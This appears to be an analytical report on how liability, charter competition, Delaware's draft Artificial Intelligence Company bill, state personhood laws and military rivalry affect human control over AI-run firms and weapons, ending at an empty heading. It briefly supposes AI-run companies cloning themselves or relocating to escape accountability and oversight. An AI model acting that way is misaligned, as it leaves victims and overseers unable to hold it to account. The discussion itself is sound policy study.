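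The American nuclear industry is the best counterexample. Shavell used the training of nuclear operators as an example of care that an insurer might not be able to see. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the power companies founded an institute that inspects plants and evaluates how well they train their crews. The mutual company that insures the plants against damage considers these evaluations when it sets premiums. Insurers can therefore reward human skill if the possible losses are large enough to justify the cost of close inspection. For AI-run firms, planting errors would be a much cheaper way to measure how well human reviewers catch them.

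Insurers might also pay for human employees because people fail differently from machines. If 1,000 clients use the same model and it fails, a few employees at each who can run the business without it might reduce a $1 billion loss. The insurer would want these employees mainly as a reserve, so they would need regular practice but wouldn't have to approve anything on a normal day.

Under negligence rules, firms would bring people back to sign off on decisions if courts treated human approval as evidence of reasonable care, whether or not those people read the files. Strict liability removes this incentive, because human approval is no defense. It would eliminate some nominal control, but it wouldn't necessarily lead firms to give people any real control over decisions.

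Criminal liability, which some senators want and Shavell lists among the remedies, probably has the best chance of restoring control, because executives can't insure against prison the way companies insure against damages. Someone who might go to prison for what an AI system does has a strong reason to understand it and be able to stop it, which is close to what tracing requires. Much would depend on how the offense was defined. If prosecutors had to prove that the executive knew about the danger, executives would have a reason not to find out. If they didn't, firms might pay someone with little control over the system to hold the title and take the legal risk.

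Even perfect liability would cover only harm for which someone can claim compensation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence because firms and states no longer need them, and no court awards damages for that loss. A company could compensate every customer it wronged, satisfy its insurer and obey the law while no person directed anything it did.

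## Competition between jurisdictions over AI-run companies

Liability, like the other standards, depends on a government to enforce it, and companies have some choice of government. A business that sells only in Ohio can make its legal home in Delaware, where it needs only a registered agent to accept legal papers. Jurisdictions compete to attract companies by offering them favorable company law, a rivalry called charter competition. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, reports that more than 2 million companies have their legal home in the state and pay it over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. That is roughly $1,900 per resident. In Texas, the same sum would be less than $70 per resident, which helps explain why small jurisdictions compete hardest for charters.

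A small state also bears little of the harm done by the companies it charters. Suppose an AI-run company pays Delaware $1,000 a year and causes $100,000 a year in uncompensated harm, spread evenly across the American population. About 0.3% of Americans live in Delaware, so the state's residents bear about $300 of that harm. Delaware gains about $700 a year by chartering the company, and people in other states lose about $99,700.

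### Why one state's ban could fail

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that competition between jurisdictions for company charters makes it virtually impossible for any government to stop algorithms from controlling companies.

Under existing law, the directors of a Delaware corporation must be human, but the founders of a limited liability company (LLC) can arrange its management almost however they like. The law professor Shawn Bayern pointed out in 2014 that a founder could write an agreement under which the LLC does whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The program would in effect hold the company's rights to own property, sign contracts and hire lawyers. It could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. LoPucki finds that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, so changing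 American LLC law alone would not prevent this. Some lawyers doubt courts would accept a company with no members, but a founder who stayed on as a passive owner would get nearly the same result.

Companies can also move easily. An LLC can become another state's LLC by filing papers, without moving its business, and a program can move to a server abroad even faster. Copying may be even easier. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could clone themselves to escape accountability.

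The third step is that governments don't know who controls the companies they charter. Most American states charter anonymous companies, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with a law that required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so this step is about as strong now as it was in 2018.

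If one state bans or scrutinizes algorithmic control of companies, they can move to a state that doesn't, and the first state loses their fees. LoPucki therefore expects companies that can choose their regulator to end up with "no meaningful regulation at all".

LoPucki's argument about charter competition is weaker where a state can regulate a company without using its charter. LoPucki is right that company law affects outsiders, because it determines who can use a company and what the public can find out about it. But a state can also regulate the sale of insurance to its residents, and an insurer can't avoid that rule by incorporating elsewhere. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a ban on AI managers in company law than to a rule about how any company must treat its customers.

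### What charter competition has done so far

Lawyers have argued for half a century about whether charter competition lowers standards. William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, described it in 1974 as a "race for the bottom" in which Delaware won business by favoring managers over shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose charter let managers cheat them, so managers who needed capital would choose a state with good law. Roberta Romano later called the competition the "genius of American corporate law". LoPucki disagrees but concedes that most academics view it favorably.

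The evidence on share prices is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, as Winter would predict. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage had disappeared after 1996 and had never applied to large companies. Share prices only measure how competition affects investors. Winter's mechanism protects people who look at a company's charter before paying, but households don't look at an insurer's charter before buying home insurance.

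Cary and LoPucki have more historical support on what happens to a state that tightens its rules alone. New Jersey was the leading legal home of large American companies until 1913, when it passed strict antitrust laws. Companies left for Delaware, and New Jersey never recovered its position, even after repealing most of the laws in 1917. Delaware has recently faced similar pressure. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and the next year Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners.

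Europe's experience is the most relevant evidence for AI-run companies because it concerns minimum capital, one of the remedies for judgment-proof firms. Danish law required a new private company to have about $30,000. A Danish couple avoided this by forming a British company, Centros, which needed almost no capital, and running the business through a Danish branch. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register the branch. Marco Becht and colleagues counted more than 67,000 British companies that people from other EU countries set up between 2003 and 2006. Germany introduced a company form with a €1 minimum in 2008, the Netherlands abolished its minimum for private companies in 2012, and Denmark lowered its own in stages.

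### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may be the first state to offer a charter designed for AI managers. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to work on one after state legislators passed a resolution on the subject. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

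The act would require an AIC to have a single owner and to be managed by an AI agent that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt companies from some of its rules. A committee chaired by Delaware's Secretary of State would decide which applicants to admit. Each test could last up to two years, and the act would expire after three unless legislators extended it. Applicants could ask to be exempt from almost any state rule outside criminal and consumer protection law, but the agency that enforces a rule could refuse.

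The draft gives up routine approval but keeps several powers that tracking needs. The owner can change the agent's abilities and training, read all the company's records and dissolve it at any time. Applicants must swear that they can shut the agent down. The committee must also decide whether an applicant understands the project well enough to monitor and end it. This comes close to tracing, though no individual has to have that understanding. If an AIC loses its agent, the owner must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. An owner who has never run the business may struggle to do so. The owner also can't simply keep people in charge, because a court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days.

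The draft gives more attention to answerability. The agent must document every action in a signed record, and the owner must keep the trial's records for at least two years after the trial ends. But the agent has to record only what it did, so an insurer's log could show 200 refusals without the reasons for any of them. The draft also presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent could derive from its training, which would be an enormous amount for a language model trained on much of the internet. It further presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. A customer who alleges fraud would therefore not have to prove knowledge or intent.

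However, records that companies submit to the state would not be public. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that this exemption raises questions about transparency. The committee must publish a final report, but reports during the trial are optional. AICs would therefore answer to officials and courts, but journalists and competitors would learn little about them until the trial ended.

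People could sue an AIC over its actions. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General could also ask a court to dissolve an AIC that broke the law, ran short of capital or went beyond its stated purpose. But any business that dealt with an AIC after receiving the required disclosures would have to bring disputes about the deal to Delaware's Court of Chancery. So a supplier owed $1,000 could not use the state's small claims court, and a lawyer might cost more than the debt.

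The Delaware General Assembly draft gives outsiders even less power over the trial itself. Nobody could challenge the committee's decisions to admit companies, either under the state's administrative procedure law or through any other appeal. A company suspended by the program's administrator could appeal to the committee, but a neighbor who objected to a company's admission could only complain to officials or sue after suffering harm.

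The draft, read literally, also keeps households out of the trial. Companies may test their projects only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore insure a bakery but not a family. The drafters may not have intended this, since the draft also requires AICs to tell counterparties where to take consumer complaints.

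### Whether the owner pays

The draft would protect an AIC's owner from liability in two ways. First, as with an LLC, the owner would not be liable for the company's debts merely because of being its owner, regardless of how much money the company has. The second protection would apply only if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time. Victims sometimes argue that a company was only its owner's tool, or that the owner acted through an agent and must answer for what the agent did. Under the second protection, these arguments alone would not make the owner liable.

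To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

Owners lose their protection if they use the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft counts a violation as willful even if the violator did not know but should have known that the conduct was illegal. Owners also remain liable for their own misconduct, which might include carelessly choosing or instructing the agent.

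Much of the protection could be undone by another provision, which requires the owner to add money whenever necessary to keep the company adequately capitalized. Creditors can enforce this duty. If an AIC with $1 million in assets and a required minimum of $500,000 caused $100 million of harm, it would need more than $100.5 million to be adequately capitalized again, so creditors could try to make the owner pay in about $99.5 million. Accepting that claim would nearly abolish limited liability for AICs, but if a court gave priority to the basic protection, the victims would have only $1 million to share.

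The owner might not have $99.5 million either. During the trial, every owner would have to be a Delaware company, and applicants would have to prove that they were adequately capitalized. If legislators later made AICs permanent and dropped the trial's rules, somebody could own an AIC through an LLC with almost no money, and creditors could recover little from it. An AIC can't directly own another AIC, but that blocks only the simplest chain of companies.

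### The case for the bill and the doubts about it

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) give the sponsors' case. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry. They argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law allows it, and that giving agents a legal form would make their conduct traceable and give victims someone to sue. If the United States doesn't offer such a form, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patrick Callahan, who leads the subcommittee, says agents are already making transactions and nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong.

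LoPucki and the sponsors agree that AI-run businesses can move easily between jurisdictions. LoPucki distrusts charter competition for this reason, while the sponsors see it as a reason to join the competition. The sponsors' argument is strongest for honest companies that want a recognized legal form. A company that wants to hide is unlikely to apply for a trial with audits, disclosures and an annual tax of $1,000. The trial will probably attract unusually careful companies, so legislators could learn too little about less careful ones.

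Revenue is also part of the motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". At $1,000 each, it would take 20,000 AICs to add 1% to what Delaware already collects from companies. That is a lot, but not implausible if software can run very small businesses. The same official would chair the committee that admits AICs and set their minimum capital, which affects how attractive they are. The trial limits this conflict of interest because it gives AICs access mainly to Delaware's own market, where the state's voters would notice any harm. A permanent law that let AICs sell nationwide would remove that check, and the draft already lets the committee make agreements with other states and countries to admit each other's companies.

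Critics disagree about whether the owner's protection is too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The owner's duty to add capital is one reason to share that doubt. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection excessively generous. These criticisms could both be right, since a rich owner might have to pay a very large sum while the owner of a company with no assets might pay nothing.

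On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's role. The title of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, includes the phrases "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. A federal minimum, the remedy Cary proposed in 1974, would stop states from undercutting one another, but it would not stop foreign countries from undercutting them.

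The bill had no number or sponsor in June, and Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it by November 19. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it creates a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### States that deny AI legal personhood

Other states appear to have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. Tennessee legislators considered a similar exclusion in 2025.

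These laws would do little to stop an AIC. Under Delaware's draft, the company is the legal person and the agent only manages it, just as a human manager of an LLC doesn't become the LLC. Utah could therefore deny personhood to every AI system and still deal with companies that AI systems run. Utah and Tennessee also legally recognize companies governed partly by software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and legislators there evidently saw no contradiction between this and denying AI systems personhood.

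Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI systems personhood and also bar them from serving as company officers, directors or managers. It would make the owners or users of AI responsible for the harm it causes. A company could still appoint a person who signed whatever the software proposed. Requirements for human directors have led to this kind of nominal compliance before. In 1999 an English court disqualified a resident of the Channel Island of Sark who was a director of more than 1,300 companies, which would have left him about an hour and a half a year for each if he worked 2,000 hours.

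### Keeping out a company chartered elsewhere

Suppose Ohio passes its bill and an AIC chartered in Delaware starts selling in Ohio. American courts generally let the state that chartered a company decide who may manage it and whether its owners are liable for its debts. Ohio's rule about managers would therefore probably bind only Ohio companies unless legislators clearly extended it to companies chartered elsewhere. Even then, the Constitution limits a state's power to exclude a business engaged in interstate commerce just because another state chartered it.

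Ohio has much more freedom to regulate what companies do in Ohio. In 1978 the Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running gas stations in the state, although all the producers came from elsewhere. In 2023 it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. Ohio could require any company selling to households to have a person who can reverse its decisions, and the rule would have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge if it treated Ohio companies and outside companies the same way.

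States can impose human review on insurers even more easily, because Congress gave states broad power over insurance in 1945 and insurers need permission to sell policies in each state. Ohio could require human review of refused claims as a condition of that permission. A home insurer that then moved its charter to Delaware or the Marshall Islands, which has let software-governed organizations register as LLCs since 2022, would still have to pay people to review the claims it refused in Ohio.

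Enforcement is harder when a company has no people or property in the state. A household that wins in an Ohio court can collect in Delaware, because American states must honor one another's judgments, but a court on a distant island might refuse to enforce the judgment. Governments can still put pressure on businesses the company depends on. When Congress banned payments to illegal online casinos in 2006, the offshore company PartyGaming left the American market and lost more than half its share value in a day. The ban kept out the company with the most to lose, but some smaller casinos that cared less about the law continued to serve Americans.

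### When large markets raise standards

Access to customers can also push standards up. David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers met them rather than lose so many buyers. Other states adopted the limits, and Congress later moved national rules closer to them. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for California then supported stricter rules in Europe, which would burden their rivals more. But California needs federal permission to set its own limits, and in 2025 Congress revoked permission for several of the newest ones.

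Anu Bradford has made a similar argument about the European Union since 2012. In her account of the "Brussels effect", a jurisdiction can set standards for the world if it has a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to follow different ones in different places, and the rules must concern something that can't move away, such as consumers. Charters don't meet this last condition, because a company can move its legal home while its customers stay where they are.

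Software companies can often offer separate versions under different rules by checking where each customer lives, whereas carmakers need different parts for a different engine. In 2018, just before the EU's data protection law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the law would not cover them. Apple at first opened iPhones to rival app stores only in the EU, where the law required it.

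Suppose the insurer with 10,000 claims a day receives 1,000 of them from a state that requires human review. At $5 per review, complying there costs $5,000 a day. Reviewing every claim would cost $50,000, so a profit-seeking insurer would review only the claims from that state. Whether it can comply profitably also depends on the size of the state's market. Suppose it earns $8 per claim before paying for the review, and maintaining a separate procedure for the state costs another $1,000 a day regardless of the number of claims. With 1,000 claims a day, it would make $2,000. With 100, it would lose $700, so it would raise its prices or leave the state.

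### Which way each standard is likely to move

Human control is likely to decline where it depends on company law. A state that requires the companies it registers to have human managers gains little, because companies can register elsewhere or hire a nominal director. Human control can last where it is a condition of selling, as with the two-pilot rule for airliners. But companies can drop human review for customers elsewhere, so the standard would probably survive in the places that require it without spreading far beyond them.

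Answerability has a better chance of spreading. A company that must keep logs for European customers may find it simplest to use one logging system everywhere, since storing records costs little. The logs would then exist even where no law requires them, though customers there might have no right to see them. Information about owners, however, comes from the chartering state. The Treasury's retreat in 2025 suggests that this part of answerability will stay weak unless banks or licensing authorities demand the owners' names.

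Whether decisions become harder to contest depends largely on which court hears the dispute. In 1991 the US Supreme Court enforced a clause on a Washington State couple's cruise tickets that required them to sue in Florida. American companies can therefore often choose a distant court, and Delaware's draft would make that choice for them. EU law generally lets consumers sue in their own country's courts if a company directs its business there, whatever the contract says. An AI-run company can't weaken that right by changing its charter. Legislators could weaken it, though the British data reform kept the right to contest automated decisions while loosening limits on them.

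Outcome accountability depends on two sets of rules. The law of the place where the harm occurs usually determines how much the company owes, and even under Delaware's draft, other states' law may govern injuries. The law of the chartering state usually determines whether anyone else pays when the company's money runs out. Europe's experience with minimum capital suggests that competition will erode this second set of rules. Delaware's draft is a partial counterexample because it would add a capital requirement that the state's ordinary LLCs don't have, but the requirement's strength depends on a figure that the Secretary of State hasn't set.

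A jurisdiction with a large market can make up for weak charters elsewhere by requiring companies that do business there to prove that they can pay for harm they cause. Countries such as Panama and Liberia have long competed to register ships, much as jurisdictions compete to charter companies. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress required most large ships that use American ports to prove that they can pay for a spill, whatever flag they fly. The industry's traditional insurers refused to provide the guarantees, and some people predicted that tankers would stop coming. New insurers provided them instead, and tankers continued to use American ports. A state could likewise require any AI-run company that sells to its residents to carry insurance there, provided that the state could find the company and an insurer would cover it.

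## Military and geopolitical rivalry

A state can bar an uninsured company from selling to its residents, but it has no similar power over a rival's army. When the SEC banned naked access, the ban covered every broker, so none lost business to a competitor by obeying. No authority can impose a rule on every state in this way. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both countries accept its jurisdiction, and no one can force a nuclear power to obey its rulings. States that want a common rule have to agree on it, monitor one another, and punish a breach with sanctions or by breaking the rule themselves.

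Defeat is also harder to recover from in war than in business. When an insurer fails, its customers find another one and its owners can start again. A state that loses a war may lose territory or its government for good, so leaders may accept a considerable risk from their own weapons to make defeat slightly less likely. But states rarely disappear, so competition weakens human oversight mostly through imitation. An army that sees a rival win without requiring human approval can copy the practice before it has lost anything itself.

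The argument that people are too slow to make military decisions is strong for missile defense and much weaker for fixed targets on land. An antiship missile that crosses the horizon 25 kilometers away at 700 meters a second arrives in about 36 seconds, so warships carry guns such as the American Phalanx, which can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Most military decisions leave more time. Planners can spend weeks on a list of buildings to bomb, and a few more minutes of checking per building would rarely lose a war.

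### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race between AI developers in which each can gain speed by giving up safety. They note that the model also applies to other races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

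Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of d. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the result is more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity fell by half, or if µ doubled, both would choose full safety.

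More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, there is no risk if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. In the last case, the leader can see how close its rival is. To overtake a leader with safety s and a lead of L, the rival would have to cut its own safety to s − L. At full enmity, the rival will do this whenever the leader's safety is higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is 0.2 or lower.

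If s stands for human oversight of armies, the model implies that states keep more of it when they fear each other less, when there are fewer of them, and when victory depends more on having better forces than on the time saved by removing oversight. That last condition fits a long bombing campaign better than missile defense. Weak states should be the most tempted to remove oversight, because in the version where each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take the risks. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players likewise chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. However, the players were individuals in a simplified game, while generals have staffs, allies and much more to lose.

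Some of the model's assumptions fit armies badly. It assumes a single race with a single prize, while armies compete for decades. It also assumes that oversight only slows a team down, but oversight can help an army, as when a reviewer stops a missile from being wasted on an empty warehouse. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a government that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory. Finally, a disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, but a bomb that hits the wrong building in another country hurts that country more than the one that launched it.

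The result about information also may not generalize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The two results probably differ because the teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot later reward a rival's restraint. Rivals who meet repeatedly can agree to go slowly, but each needs to see whether the other is doing so.

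### When restraint is still rational

Much depends on who suffers if the system fails. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on the player who ignores safety. Careful players spend resources on safety and advance more slowly. In a simplified version, suppose two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning if both are careful. If only one is reckless, it always finishes first, but its system fails 20% of the time, so it gets the prize 80% of the time. If both are reckless, each gets the prize 40% of the time. Each rival does better by being reckless whatever the other does, but when both are reckless, both are worse off than if they had been careful.

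If reckless systems failed 60% of the time, a reckless state would win only 40% of the time against a careful rival, so it would do better to be careful too, even without a treaty or inspectors. Fudenberg and Koh similarly conclude that low risk sustains endless racing and high risk rules it out.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the real situation is closer to the second case, and that a self-interested state should hold back. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state should race whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes catastrophe more likely for the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it gives opponents a reason to race.

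This argument works only on governments that believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A few people willing to take the risk could be enough to start a race. But official warnings are getting harder to ignore. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

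Whether a state should keep human approval for weapons again depends on how much of the harm from a disaster it would bear itself. Suppose removing human approval would raise the state's chance of winning a war by five percentage points but add a 2% chance of a disaster. If the state bore all the harm, it should keep human approval whenever the harm would be more than 2.5 times the value of victory. If it bore only a tenth, the total harm would have to be more than 25 times the value of victory.

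A false alarm in a nuclear warning system endangers the state that operates the system. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An automatic launch would have brought retaliation on the Soviet Union. This danger may help explain why the first promise between the United States and China about human control, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024, concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has much to gain by breaking it. Errors in choosing targets for conventional bombs mainly harm foreigners, so states have much less self-interested reason to keep human oversight of those decisions.

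### Checking another state's oversight

Arms inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and take years to build, but a requirement for human approval is much harder to verify. A drone that asks an operator for permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a ship's gun may have a switch between the two modes. Even if inspectors watched operators approve practice strikes at a base, their hosts could remove the approval step from thousands of drones that night with a software update. They might have an innocent reason to keep the update ready, because an enemy can jam the radio link, and a drone that needs permission can't fire without that link.

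Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, showing what the operator saw and when the operator approved it. The state would give an international body only a hash, which is a short code computed from the record. Changing the record would change the code. If another state complained about an attack, inspectors could ask for the record and check it against the code. The state would not have to reveal its other operations, and an attack with no code on file would be evidence of a breach.

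The code proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but not that the operator looked at the images, since a program could press the button. Within a country, a regulator can plant errors among real cases to test whether reviewers pay attention, but no army would let foreigners put false targets into its targeting system. An outsider could therefore confirm nominal control at best.

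Accountability for outcomes is much easier to check. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. Outsiders could see that people had died, and could check whether the families were paid, without inspecting the ship's software. But payment took more than seven years, and no one could have forced the United States to make it.

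Outsiders can check for answerability by seeing whether a government publishes an explanation and names who made the decision, but they usually can't test the explanation because the evidence is secret. Contestability hardly applies to an air strike, since nobody can appeal one afterward. It applies better to military decisions that last, such as holding a prisoner or keeping someone on a watch list. Red Cross delegates who visit prisons can find out whether prisoners get a hearing, and outsiders can easily observe a release.

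### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to a military can try to protect human control through its terms of sale. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept this term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

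Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days.

Rival suppliers were more flexible. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses of its model on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline and said that it kept limits similar to Anthropic's. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the same clause would allow more.

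Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She permanently blocked the measures in her case. But Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon could not use the dispute to make other agencies and contractors cut ties with the company.

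The second case concerned a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the exclusion still in force, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

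Losing the contract cost Anthropic little. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much greater threat because it reached other customers. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published in Law360, advised defense contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that did both military and civilian work might well decide to drop Claude rather than keep it for only half its staff. An ordinary customer that rejects a supplier's terms can only take its own business elsewhere, but the government could also drive away other customers, so refusing its terms could cost Anthropic many times the value of the contract.

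The dispute therefore supports part of the argument that competition removes oversight. Anthropic kept the standard in its terms and stayed in business, but it lost its share of the military market because the Pentagon could replace it with suppliers that set looser limits. Anthropic would probably have had more success if every major developer had insisted on the same limits, since the Pentagon could hardly have excluded them all. But such coordination would have been fragile, because the first company to give way would have won the contracts.

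The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that voters can replace a government that uses weapons badly but not a software company's directors. Its lawyers added that Anthropic might disable or change its model during a war. Control in the sense of tracking and tracing doesn't specify whose reasons a system should follow, and a commander who needs a supplier's approval has less control over the weapon than one who doesn't. But "any lawful use" is a low standard, because American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's two limits would be better placed in a statute, which would also bind its rivals.

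### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Even at that pace, about one target every 86 seconds, people could still have checked each one. If 20 teams had worked around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners had probably prepared many of the strikes before the war. But half an hour helps only if the reviewers have current information and the authority to stop a strike.

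One strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

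Those explanations could all be partly true. Software might have selected the building from old data, and a person might have approved it without looking for newer images. If so, a person was in the loop and tracking still failed, because the decision did not respond to the fact that the building was a school. Tracking would also have failed if people had done everything by hand from the same old data. Whether anyone had the time and the duty to check the data is therefore more important than whether the error is blamed on AI or on outdated intelligence. Officials say the military ignored warnings, which suggests that somebody may have tried to check.

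Tracing is also in doubt, because the model's supplier did not know how the military had used it, and Palantir, the officers who approved the strike and the analysts who maintained the data each knew only part of the process. Amodei's uncertainty also weakens the case for relying on a supplier's terms. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model on a secret network can't tell whether the customer has kept to those terms.

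On the public evidence, the military met only the standard of nominal control, and only if a person approved the strike. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so nobody had answered publicly for the decision. The children and their families had no way to contest it. American law generally excludes combat harm from the claims that foreigners can bring, which leaves compensation to the government's discretion.

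### American policy and the talks in Geneva

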